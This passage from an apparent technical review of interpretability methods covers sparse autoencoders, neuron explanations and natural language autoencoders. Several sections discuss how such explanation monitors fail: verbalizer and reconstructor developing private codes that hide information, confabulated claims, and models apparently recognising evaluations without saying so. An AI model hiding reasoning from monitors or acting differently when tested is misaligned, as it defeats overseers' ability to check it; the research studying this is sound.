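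Bypass made the important features much more reproducible. In the models with the problem, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The gains in accuracy were smaller except in Qwen, where the error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% and the damage to the loss fell by 43.8%. In the other models, the error fell by 0.8–4.9% and the damage by 0.6–10.6%. Bypass uses one extra number per token, but an SAE with 63 active features plus PC1 kept 68–99% of the gain in the four models where Delisle and Tan tested it.

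For an existing SAE, they recommend leaving features aligned with PC1 out of the ranking. This excludes less than 4% of features, requires no retraining and gives about the same reproducibility as bypass.

Neither remedy explains what the PC1 component represents. Bypass copies the component's value from the real activation, so a good score with bypass is evidence only about the remaining directions. In those directions, the SAEs still miss 14–28% of the variance in the seven models in the table, apart from small differences between runs. Bypass features also aren't more useful in every respect. In four text-classification tasks, classifiers that used 20 bypass features scored, on average, within one percentage point of those that used 20 ordinary ones.

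How much the problem affects published SAEs depends on how their developers prepared the activations. The error outside PC1 is typically only 2–5% larger than the total error for Gemma Scope, but about twice the total for its successor, Gemma Scope 2. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 first rescale each activation to a standard length. The two errors are nearly equal on the rescaled activations, but on the original activations the error outside PC1 is 10.9 times the total.

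Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for the Qwen models, shows the effect most clearly. Its developers left extremely large activations out of the training data. When Delisle and Tan tested an SAE for layer 7 of Qwen3-8B on all tokens, it did slightly worse than always predicting the mean. When they removed the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations, it explained 76% of the variance. For an SAE at layer 18, the removal lowered the score from 77% to 67%. A variance-explained figure therefore means little unless the researcher says which tokens it covers and how they scaled the activations.

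Another option is whitening, which rescales the principal components so that the largest no longer dominates. For Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening raised the SAE's total error to 2.4 times that of the ordinary SAE but lowered the error outside PC1 by 39%. The loss with the reconstruction inserted fell from 2.505 to 2.465, the same as with bypass. A researcher choosing by total variance explained would have rejected the whitened SAE despite its lower loss.

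### Variables of the data or variables of the network

All of these corrections rest on the assumption that a good sparse description of the activations is a good description of what the network represents. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disputes this. It argues that methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Features of the activations help to explain their statistical structure, while features of the model are the variables that the network's own computations use. The two can differ because the activations inherit structure from the data, whether or not a later layer uses it.

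The three variables 120° apart show how a better score can lead to a worse list of variables. The SAE with the three correct directions missed 12.5% of the variance. If the three opposite directions, $-w_1$, $-w_2$ and $-w_3$, are added, an SAE can explain 100% of the variance with a single active feature, because each activation is exactly one of the six directions. This dictionary beats the correct one on both error and sparsity. But its three added features stand for combinations that occur in the data, such as "variables 2 and 3 are both on", and a next layer that reads the three variables separately does not need them.

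The same preference for fewer active features affects real SAEs when one concept includes another. Suppose the activation for a dog is the sum of a direction for animals and a direction for dogs. The SAE can use a single feature that points along the sum, and stop using the animal feature on dogs. *A is for Absorption* calls this feature absorption and found it in hundreds of SAEs trained on language models. A feature that appears to mean "animal" then silently fails to activate on some animals. The paper suggests that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE isn't enough to fix the problem, because the reward for sparsity causes it.

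Readers of the Apollo essay objected that the activations may contain more clues than it allows. One reader pointed out that, in one of the essay's examples, it should be possible to see from the activations alone that the space divides into two independent parts. The essay's defenders answered that a researcher might notice the division but couldn't tell whether the network treats the parts separately. Another reader thought that several of the essay's problems amount to finding the right features but dividing them up differently from the network, which is a less serious failure. The defenders agreed that the essay was "not a knockdown argument".

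The objection is strongest against using variance explained or loss recovered as evidence for particular features, since different sets of variables can score equally well. Changing individual features and measuring the change in output is a better test, because a feature that only describes the data should have no predictable effect.

Delisle and Tan tested subject–verb agreement by copying the values of five features from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, and checking whether the model switched between "is" and "are". The test succeeded only if the model also kept its answer when they copied the same features from a sentence in which only another noun had changed. With features from the ordinary ranking, the test never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the features aligned with PC1, it succeeded 9%, 32% and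 4% of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded about 65% of the time with either ranking, and in Pythia-160M it never succeeded.

Doubling the size of the change raised the success rate to 49% in GPT-2, 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% in Qwen. So some features correspond to a variable that these networks use, but copying their normal values is often too weak an edit. The edits left the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged, and that error may contain some of the information about the subject.

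## Explanations in words as predictors of activations

Researchers usually describe a neuron or a sparse-autoencoder feature in words, such as "days of the week". This description is a hypothesis about when the neuron or feature will be active, so researchers can test it by predicting activations from it. A language model can take the description as input, unlike a regression. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to turn descriptions into predicted activations, at first for one neuron at a time and more recently for the whole vector.

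### Simulating a neuron from its description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied such a test to about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages in which the neuron was active and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by using the explanation to predict its activation at every token of a passage. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

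Correlation ignores the scale of the predictions. If the researcher rescales them optimally, the variance explained is the square of the correlation, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%. Only about 1,700 explanations, or 0.6%, reached 0.8. OpenAI's announcement of the same title said that the vast majority scored poorly and that the method worked worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

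A good correlation doesn't show that the explanation captures what the neuron does for the network, so Bills and colleagues also ran a substitution test on single neurons, with mean ablation as the baseline.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on the words it describes and on no others. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. On average, the neuron responded to 64% of the fitting words (the explanation's precision). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. The researchers also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and only 50% of those fit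 the explanation (its recall).

These explanations still did far better than explanations taken from other neurons, which had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of zero. But explanations with higher simulation scores didn't tend to have higher F1 scores. The correlation was −0.1, although all 300 explanations came from the top of the range of simulation scores, which makes any correlation harder to see.

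Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to the passages used to compute the simulation score. Five of the ten passages contain the tokens that activate the neuron most, and the other five are random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong for half the words it covers. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is about 0.5%, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, makes the same criticism, using the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but simulation scoring tends to favour such explanations because it rewards recall more than precision.

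Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions to test whether the neurons affect the output in the way their explanations suggest. If a neuron represents years, inserting its activation from a prompt about another year should change how the model completes "The year after 2023 is". They found no evidence that the neurons affect the output through the concepts named in their explanations. This may be due to testing single neurons as much as to explaining them in words, because information about years could be spread over many neurons, and changing one might then have no visible effect.

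Researchers have since used simulation to train models that write explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. The target answer for each feature was the description whose simulated activations correlated best with the real ones. On features not seen in training, the best descriptions scored about 0.45, slightly above the 0.43 of the features' published labels. A model trained this way may also learn to write descriptions that are too broad, since broad descriptions seldom lower the simulation score.

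### Describing a whole activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) predicts an entire activation from text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An NLA consists of two language models, each adapted from a copy of the model under study:

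- The verbalizer receives the activation at the place in a fixed prompt where a word's embedding would normally go. It writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens, usually four or five short paragraphs.
- The reconstructor reads only the explanation. It keeps the layers up to the one that produced the activation and predicts the activation from its own state at the last token, using a linear map plus a constant.

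Let $h$ be the activation, $z$ an explanation sampled from the verbalizer and $R(z)$ the reconstructor's prediction. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2 .$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 before calculating the variance explained, so the score measures how well the explanation predicts the activation's direction, not its size.

An explanation can lower the loss without being true or even readable. When the researchers started with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the variance explained kept rising. They therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably rely on to predict the next words. The researchers then train the verbalizer to produce this summary from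 the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start, an NLA typically explains 30–40% of the variance.

The next stage trains both models on reconstruction. The researchers can update the reconstructor by ordinary regression, but an explanation is a sequence of separate words, so the error can't pass back through it to adjust the verbalizer. They train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning instead. The reward for an explanation rises as the squared error falls, and training makes explanations with high rewards more likely. A penalty on the KL divergence from the warm-started verbalizer discourages it from drifting away from readable English.

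After training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 60–80% of the variance. The variance explained grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised the variance explained from 38% to 71%.

Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA computes its variables from the activation it has to predict, but it is more flexible because its explanation can contain any text and the reconstructor can learn any way of decoding it. An NLA could get a high score by copying the input, since the input determines the activation. The explanations sometimes quote the input, but they are too short to reproduce all of it, because the activations come from texts of more than 500 tokens.

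An NLA's explanations could also be in a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the variance explained fell only slightly. It fell much more when they cut each explanation to two or three sentences or removed contradictory claims, but those edits also remove information.

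### Changing a rhyme by editing an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether changing an explanation changes the model's behaviour as expected. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model plans its rhyme. They edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two predictions to the real activation at that token.

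The edit worked about half the time. When the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Some of its other answers made little sense, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A stricter test replaces the activation with the one predicted from the edited explanation. This changed the rhyme in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning, but not in Opus 4.6. The Opus result may mean that the plan matters more at another layer, that several tokens carry it, or that the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

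Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the added vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the activation. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the model's answers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

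### Invented details

The explanations often contain false claims about the input, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. For example, an explanation of a text about Korean historical records described the text as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals that the text didn't mention. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. The rate of false claims stayed about the same as reconstruction improved.

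The researchers tested whether the reconstructor could detect false claims by deleting claims one at a time. On average, removing a true claim increased the error more than removing a false one. The results for individual texts were noisy, so they call the reconstructor a weak check on single claims. Repetition was a better sign, since claims that appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

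The reconstruction score can miss false claims. In the earlier example of an activation $(3a, b)$, with a total variance of 10, an explanation might state the values of $a$ and $b$, and sometimes also a false value for a third variable, $c$, which the score can miss because $c$ doesn't affect the activation.

| Explanation | Reconstruction | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| States $a$ and $b$ correctly | $(3a, b)$ | 100% |
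| States only $a$ | $(3a, 0)$ | 90% |
| States $a$ correctly and $b$ wrongly | $(3a, -b)$ | 60% |
| States $a$ and $b$ correctly and $c$ wrongly | $(3a, b)$ | 100% |
| Always states the opposite of $b$, and the reconstructor reverses it | $(3a, b)$ | 100% |

When the reconstructor interprets the explanation literally, a false claim about $b$ reduces the variance explained more than leaving $b$ out does. The reduction is smaller when the variable accounts for less of the variance. If the activation were $(3a, 0.1b)$, stating $b$ wrongly would still leave the variance explained at 99.6%. A false claim about $c$ causes no reduction, because the reconstructor learns to ignore it. Consistently false claims about $b$ also cause no reduction if the reconstructor can decode them.

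### Picking out the activation or the truth

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes two abilities that an explanation might give its reader: identification, which is telling which of several activations the explanation describes, and discrimination, which is telling a true description of an activation from a false one. Training rewards only the reconstruction of one activation, so it doesn't reward explanations for ruling out false descriptions.

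Denamganaï tested a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 40 conversations. He scored each explanation by running it through the reconstructor and measuring the cosine similarity between the result and the real activation. This is a generous test of what a human reader could learn, because the reader would never see the activation. The correct explanation scored higher than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. In another test, the method picked the right activation from 40 candidates 95.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance.

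For the discrimination test, another language model changed one claim in each explanation and left almost everything else alone. In one case, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of what the user was asking about. The original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. With just 35 conversations, the 95% interval ran from 47.1% to 72.8%. Altering two or four claims didn't help much, and the original won between 56% and 64% of the time.

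Changing one word hardly affects the score because the reconstructions are already about 22 degrees from the real activations. The change moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error, so the new error is about $\sqrt{22^2+1.6^2}$, or 22.06 degrees. Describing a different conversation adds nearly 24 degrees. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds about 1.8 degrees, so new wording increases the error more than a false claim does.

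Making claims false did have some effect. By comparison, when Denamganaï swapped words without trying to make a claim false, the original scored better than the altered version 48–51% of the time, which is chance. This agrees with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that the reconstructor gives a weak signal about truth.

The experiment could exaggerate the failure. Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original explanation is true and checks only that the new claim is absent from the conversation. But explanations contain many false claims, so some edits may have replaced one false claim with another. In those cases, a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer the original. This problem doesn't affect the trademark example, but it may affect the average.

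### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested 1,517 specific claims in explanations from a released NLA for the same Qwen model. He reversed one claim at a time and counted the reconstruction as depending on that claim if the score fell by more than a set threshold. The explanations scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the claims, or 4.2% at his most lenient threshold.

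Dingeto describes the 2% as a lower bound. As a control, he tested for a topic that the activations were known to encode, and the test detected it only 28% of the time. Probes he trained on the activations recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy and the general subject with about 18%, after correction for chance. Many of the details therefore seem to be missing from the activations, and the verbalizer can fill them in with plausible guesses without penalty, as with $c$ in the table.

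In another experiment, Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace listings, whose facts were known exactly. In all five runs, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction relied on false statements. To confirm this, he replaced the reconstructor with one that had not trained alongside the verbalizer. The reconstruction then relied much less on the false statements but still relied on the true ones.

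The evidence for private codes in the released NLAs is much weaker. Denamganaï had another language model reword the explanations without changing their meaning, and the typical reconstruction moved only 2.1% of the way towards the reconstruction for a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15%, so the reconstructor depends on word order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paraphrases and translations also suggest that private codes play little part. Private codes are a proven risk of the training method, but they probably don't account for most of the false claims in the published explanations.

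Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that linear probes can read chosen facts from its activations. Explanations from NLAs trained on the artificial models were then almost always correct about those facts. For Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text, the explanations were correct about only 44–46% of the facts, compared with almost none without the extra training. But a separate probe separated true claims from false ones well, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. Probing is the stricter test here because a probe tests for one fact, while the reconstruction score averages over the whole activation.

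### Predicting a distribution instead of a point

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the usefulness and the truth of explanations separately. A language model that saw only the explanations from four released NLAs answered questions about the original texts with 79–86% accuracy and picked the text's real continuation out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time. But when a second language model compared the explanations with the texts, it found that the texts contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims.

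The second figure probably overstates how often the explanations are wrong about the activations, because the judge sees only the text before the activation's position. An explanation that correctly reports a planned "rabbit" would count as unsupported, since the first line of the couplet doesn't contain the word. However, Lek and colleagues also found names in the explanations that the text contradicted. One text gave a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation offered three other names.

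They also repeated the training on three open models. As reconstruction improved, the explanations became more useful but also contained more unsupported claims and writing faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a steady rate of false claims in their own NLAs. The studies used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement. Neither study found that better reconstruction makes the claims more accurate.

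Lek and colleagues also prove that the training reward misses some information. The activation $h$ and its prediction $u$ both have length 1, so

$$\lVert h-u\rVert^2=2-2\,h\cdot u .$$

For a given explanation, let $\mu$ be the average of the activations that could have produced it. The expected error, $2-2\,\mu\cdot u$, reaches its minimum of $2-2\lVert\mu\rVert$ when $u$ points along $\mu$. The best possible reward therefore depends only on the average activation. Suppose the activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but the average is still zero and the error is still 2, so training does not favor this explanation over one that contains no information.

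Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards the verbalizer for predicting the distribution of possible activations. The reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and must recover the clean one. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", an explanation that says "left or right" rules out "up" and earns a higher reward. On the three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims and fewer writing faults. But it still rewards an explanation for helping to predict the activation, so a false claim that doesn't change the predicted distribution isn't penalized. Lek and colleagues accept that the method may reward unsupported wording.

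### Identifying a state and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the problem lies in the test itself, because a successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to recover the activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. A false description can still identify something. If two neighbours both wrongly believe that a dentist lives in the corner house, one can still direct the other there by calling it "the dentist's house".

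Šekrst and Geld contrast this with testing an explanation by intervention. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the explanation had been wrong, the intervention could have shown it. In an NLA, the model that checks the explanation was trained together with the model that wrote it, so the check isn't fully independent. Šekrst and Geld admit that the Texas experiment isn't fully independent either, because the feature came from a substitute model trained to imitate Claude, but the researchers observed the effect in Claude itself.

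This distinction matters most for claims about what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations suggested awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it in its own words. The explanations suggested awareness in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate of such explanations rose when the researchers pushed the activations in the direction associated with being tested, and tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic.

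Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would change in the same ways. They make a similar point about the reward experiment. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react as if it had read that even numbers are penalized. The vector's effect on the choice therefore doesn't show that the original state was a belief.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim less than their critics sometimes imply. They state that the loss doesn't require an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation, and that the verbalizer might infer things the activation doesn't contain. They advise researchers to look for recurring themes in the explanations, be suspicious of single details and confirm conclusions by other methods. Šekrst and Geld direct part of their criticism at Anthropic's public announcement, which described the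 method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, because readers may take such text as testimony.

NLAs used in the recommended way have led to discoveries that didn't depend on the reconstruction score. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian and other languages. The explanations referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

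Other researchers have confirmed some descriptions against known answers. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined activations in the pattern "king" minus "man" plus "woman" and asked the verbalizer to describe the result. Across four open models, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected word (here "queen"), and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. In cases where the verbalizer never named the expected word from the activation of the third word (here "woman") alone, it did so from the combination 77–82% of the time. The verbalizers were trained only on single activations, so memorized pairings are unlikely to explain this success.

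The critics' experiments and the favourable ones mostly measure different things. Theme-level descriptions usually match something in the activation, and the reconstruction score gives some support for them because changing the theme changes the prediction a lot. The score gives almost no support for a particular name, number or quotation. Researchers can check those details against the input text, but not a claim that the model suspects a test. The summaries used in the warm start may encourage such claims, because the prompt asked Claude to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'". To tell whether a state represents a suspected test or only an artificial-looking prompt, researchers would need an intervention for which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

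## Checks against known answers and random baselines

A prediction score is hard to judge on its own. A dictionary that explains 71% of the variance in a layer's activations may contain the right features, or any dictionary of its size might score as well. To tell which, researchers need a null, the score the same procedure gives when the variables are wrong or the network has learned nothing. They can also test whether the procedure finds the right variables when those are already known. Most studies using either check have tested sparse autoencoders.

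### Artificial activations with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features. Each feature is a random direction of length 1, and each activation is the sum of about 20 features, each multiplied by a random size. They trained four SAE designs with 3,200 dictionary features and a target of 20 active features, to match the data. Besides TopK and JumpReLU, they used BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features across activations instead of the number in each one, and Matryoshka SAEs, which contain smaller dictionaries that must also reconstruct the activations on their own.

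When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 true features. In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs then explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

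The score can be this high because common features produce most of the variance. In the realistic version, the most common 8% of features account for a little over half of it. Wrong directions can explain much of the rest. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so subtracting the best multiple of that direction removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. If 20 such subtractions each removed 12% of what was left, 8% would remain. Later subtractions would probably remove less, but a large random dictionary can still approximate most vectors fairly well.

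Beating a simple baseline doesn't rule this out. In the data with equally common features, the 20 largest principal components explain only about a quarter of the variance, so the three failing designs easily beat them even though their dictionaries contain almost none of the right features.

Korznikov and colleagues left correlations between features out of their artificial data, arguing that including them would only make the task harder. But the data also seem to have more active features per dimension than real activations do. They have 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while the SAEs that the same researchers trained on a language model typically use 160 in 2,304. The researchers also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark of artificial data with correlated features. TopK again did best. With 100 active features, it explained 95% of the variance, and the average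 cosine between each true feature and its closest match was 0.83. A Matryoshka SAE with 20 active features explained 77%, with an average cosine of 0.31.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that they had prevented from learning properly. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 73,728 features and training on 500 million tokens. There were three baselines:

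- The frozen decoder keeps its dictionary of random directions throughout training. Only the encoder, which decides when each feature is active, can learn.
- The frozen encoder does the reverse. Each feature responds to a fixed random direction in the activation, and training adjusts only its threshold and the dictionary.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and can move them, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

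The researchers drew the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, which worked better than spreading them evenly.

The main comparison is between trained SAEs and baselines on three measures. Interpretability is how accurately a language model, given a description of a feature, predicts which passages activate it. The baselines scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs 0.90. Sparse probing is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the one feature most related to a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. The baselines scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about an entity, such as which country Paris is in, without altering other facts. The baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

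The probing and editing figures come from different baselines. The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active features, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

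No baseline matches the trained SAE in every column. Korznikov and colleagues tested 30 comparisons between trained SAEs and baselines for significance, covering multiple models, layers and designs. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

The editing scores also need their own null baseline. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact with how often it leaves the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One baseline for Llama-3-8B explained 0% of the variance and still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. In the two other layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53, so their near-ties with the baselines show little about either kind of SAE. In layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above 0.5,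 while the frozen-decoder SAE scored only 0.05 above it.

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline on variance and editing, but its vectors are not fully random, because training can turn each one partway toward a real feature. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point still has a component of length 0.6 in a direction that training can choose, so every dictionary vector can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, and infer that the baseline must succeed without learning real features. The calculation rules out close matches but not partial ones. When they raised the minimum cosine to the starting point to 0.95, which still allows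 a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, editing fell only to 0.681 and variance explained to 69.1%. A dictionary can therefore score well with very imprecise directions, which is a weakness of these scores, but the result doesn't show that random directions would be enough.

The frozen decoder is also a poor null for probing, because probing uses only the features' activity, which the fully trained encoder determines. The frozen encoder is a better null. It scored 0.638, where guessing gives 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

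Tests of single features may underrate SAEs if SAEs represent concepts with groups of features. Korznikov and colleagues respond that people use SAEs mainly by labelling and changing single features. When they let the classifier use five features, the best baseline was still only 3.0–7.9% behind the trained SAE. They describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

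### Networks that have learned nothing

Another null randomizes the network rather than the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random value, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. Another version kept the trained embedding and unembedding and randomized everything else. A third used the models' weights from before training. As a control, they also ran the trained models with each token's embedding replaced by a new random vector every time the token appeared.

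The interpretability scores came from a language model, which described a feature and then judged from the description whether the tokens marked in a passage activate it. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The randomized versions of the smallest models scored lower. Variance explained was also much more similar between trained and randomized models than between either and the control.

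SAE features can have accurate descriptions even in a randomized network, because the network still gives each word a consistent vector. A feature in it may really activate on the word *the*, for example. If each embedding is a sum of a few directions, $x=Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, a sum of new directions with the same sparse $z$. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparse structure in this way, and in small simulations random MLPs also seemed to create some. They claim that these scores are not evidence that SAEs learn more from trained networks, but they don't rule it out.

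One measure did distinguish trained networks from randomized ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained networks the features spread more in later layers, as one would expect if they became more abstract, while in randomized networks they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. But the control's features also spread widely because its input was noise, so a wide spread is a sign of abstraction only in features that are also interpretable.

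Heap and colleagues also report loss recovered, but consider it meaningful only for the trained model. A randomized network predicts text very badly with either the real activations or the reconstructions, so there is almost no performance to recover.

### Known variables in trained networks

An untrained network is a much stronger baseline for some variables than for others. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) studied two small transformers, one trained on chess games and one on Othello games. The models receive only lists of moves, so they have to compute any information about where the pieces are. The variables are facts about the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3", with 768 for chess and 128 for Othello.

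Karvonen and colleagues scored the SAEs in two ways. For coverage, they found the feature that best identified each fact and averaged these features' F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they selected the features that, when active, correctly indicated some fact at least 95% of the time, used them to rebuild the whole board in new games, and calculated the F1 score of the result. The table gives their best result with each method.

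| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: board | Othello: coverage | Othello: board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Here the untrained network scores close to zero on rebuilding the board. Heap and colleagues suggest that board games differ from language, where a concept often appears with particular rare words that a random network also distinguishes. The SAEs can have low coverage but high reconstruction because many features respond to combinations of pieces. A feature that is active only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4 is always right about both pieces, but it misses boards that have just one of them.

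SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features did about equally well on the usual measure, loss recovered at the same sparsity, but the larger ones identified the board better in these tests. The SAEs also scored below the linear probes, which shows that they miss information the activations contain. However, Karvonen and colleagues chose the facts themselves, so a feature for something they didn't list adds nothing to the score. Both scores also measure how well one can read the board from the features, not how much of the activation the board explains.

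In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) predict activations from known variables. They extended Makelov and colleagues' supervised dictionaries, which assign a vector to each value of a labelled attribute, to tasks that nobody had studied in detail. To find the relevant parts of a network, they took pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and used gradients to estimate how much each connection between attention heads contributes to the change in output. They then fitted the dictionaries at the connections with the largest effects. To avoid training a new SAE for each head, they selected the active features of a public residual-stream SAE that point in a similar direction to the head's output, and fitted new coefficients by least squares.

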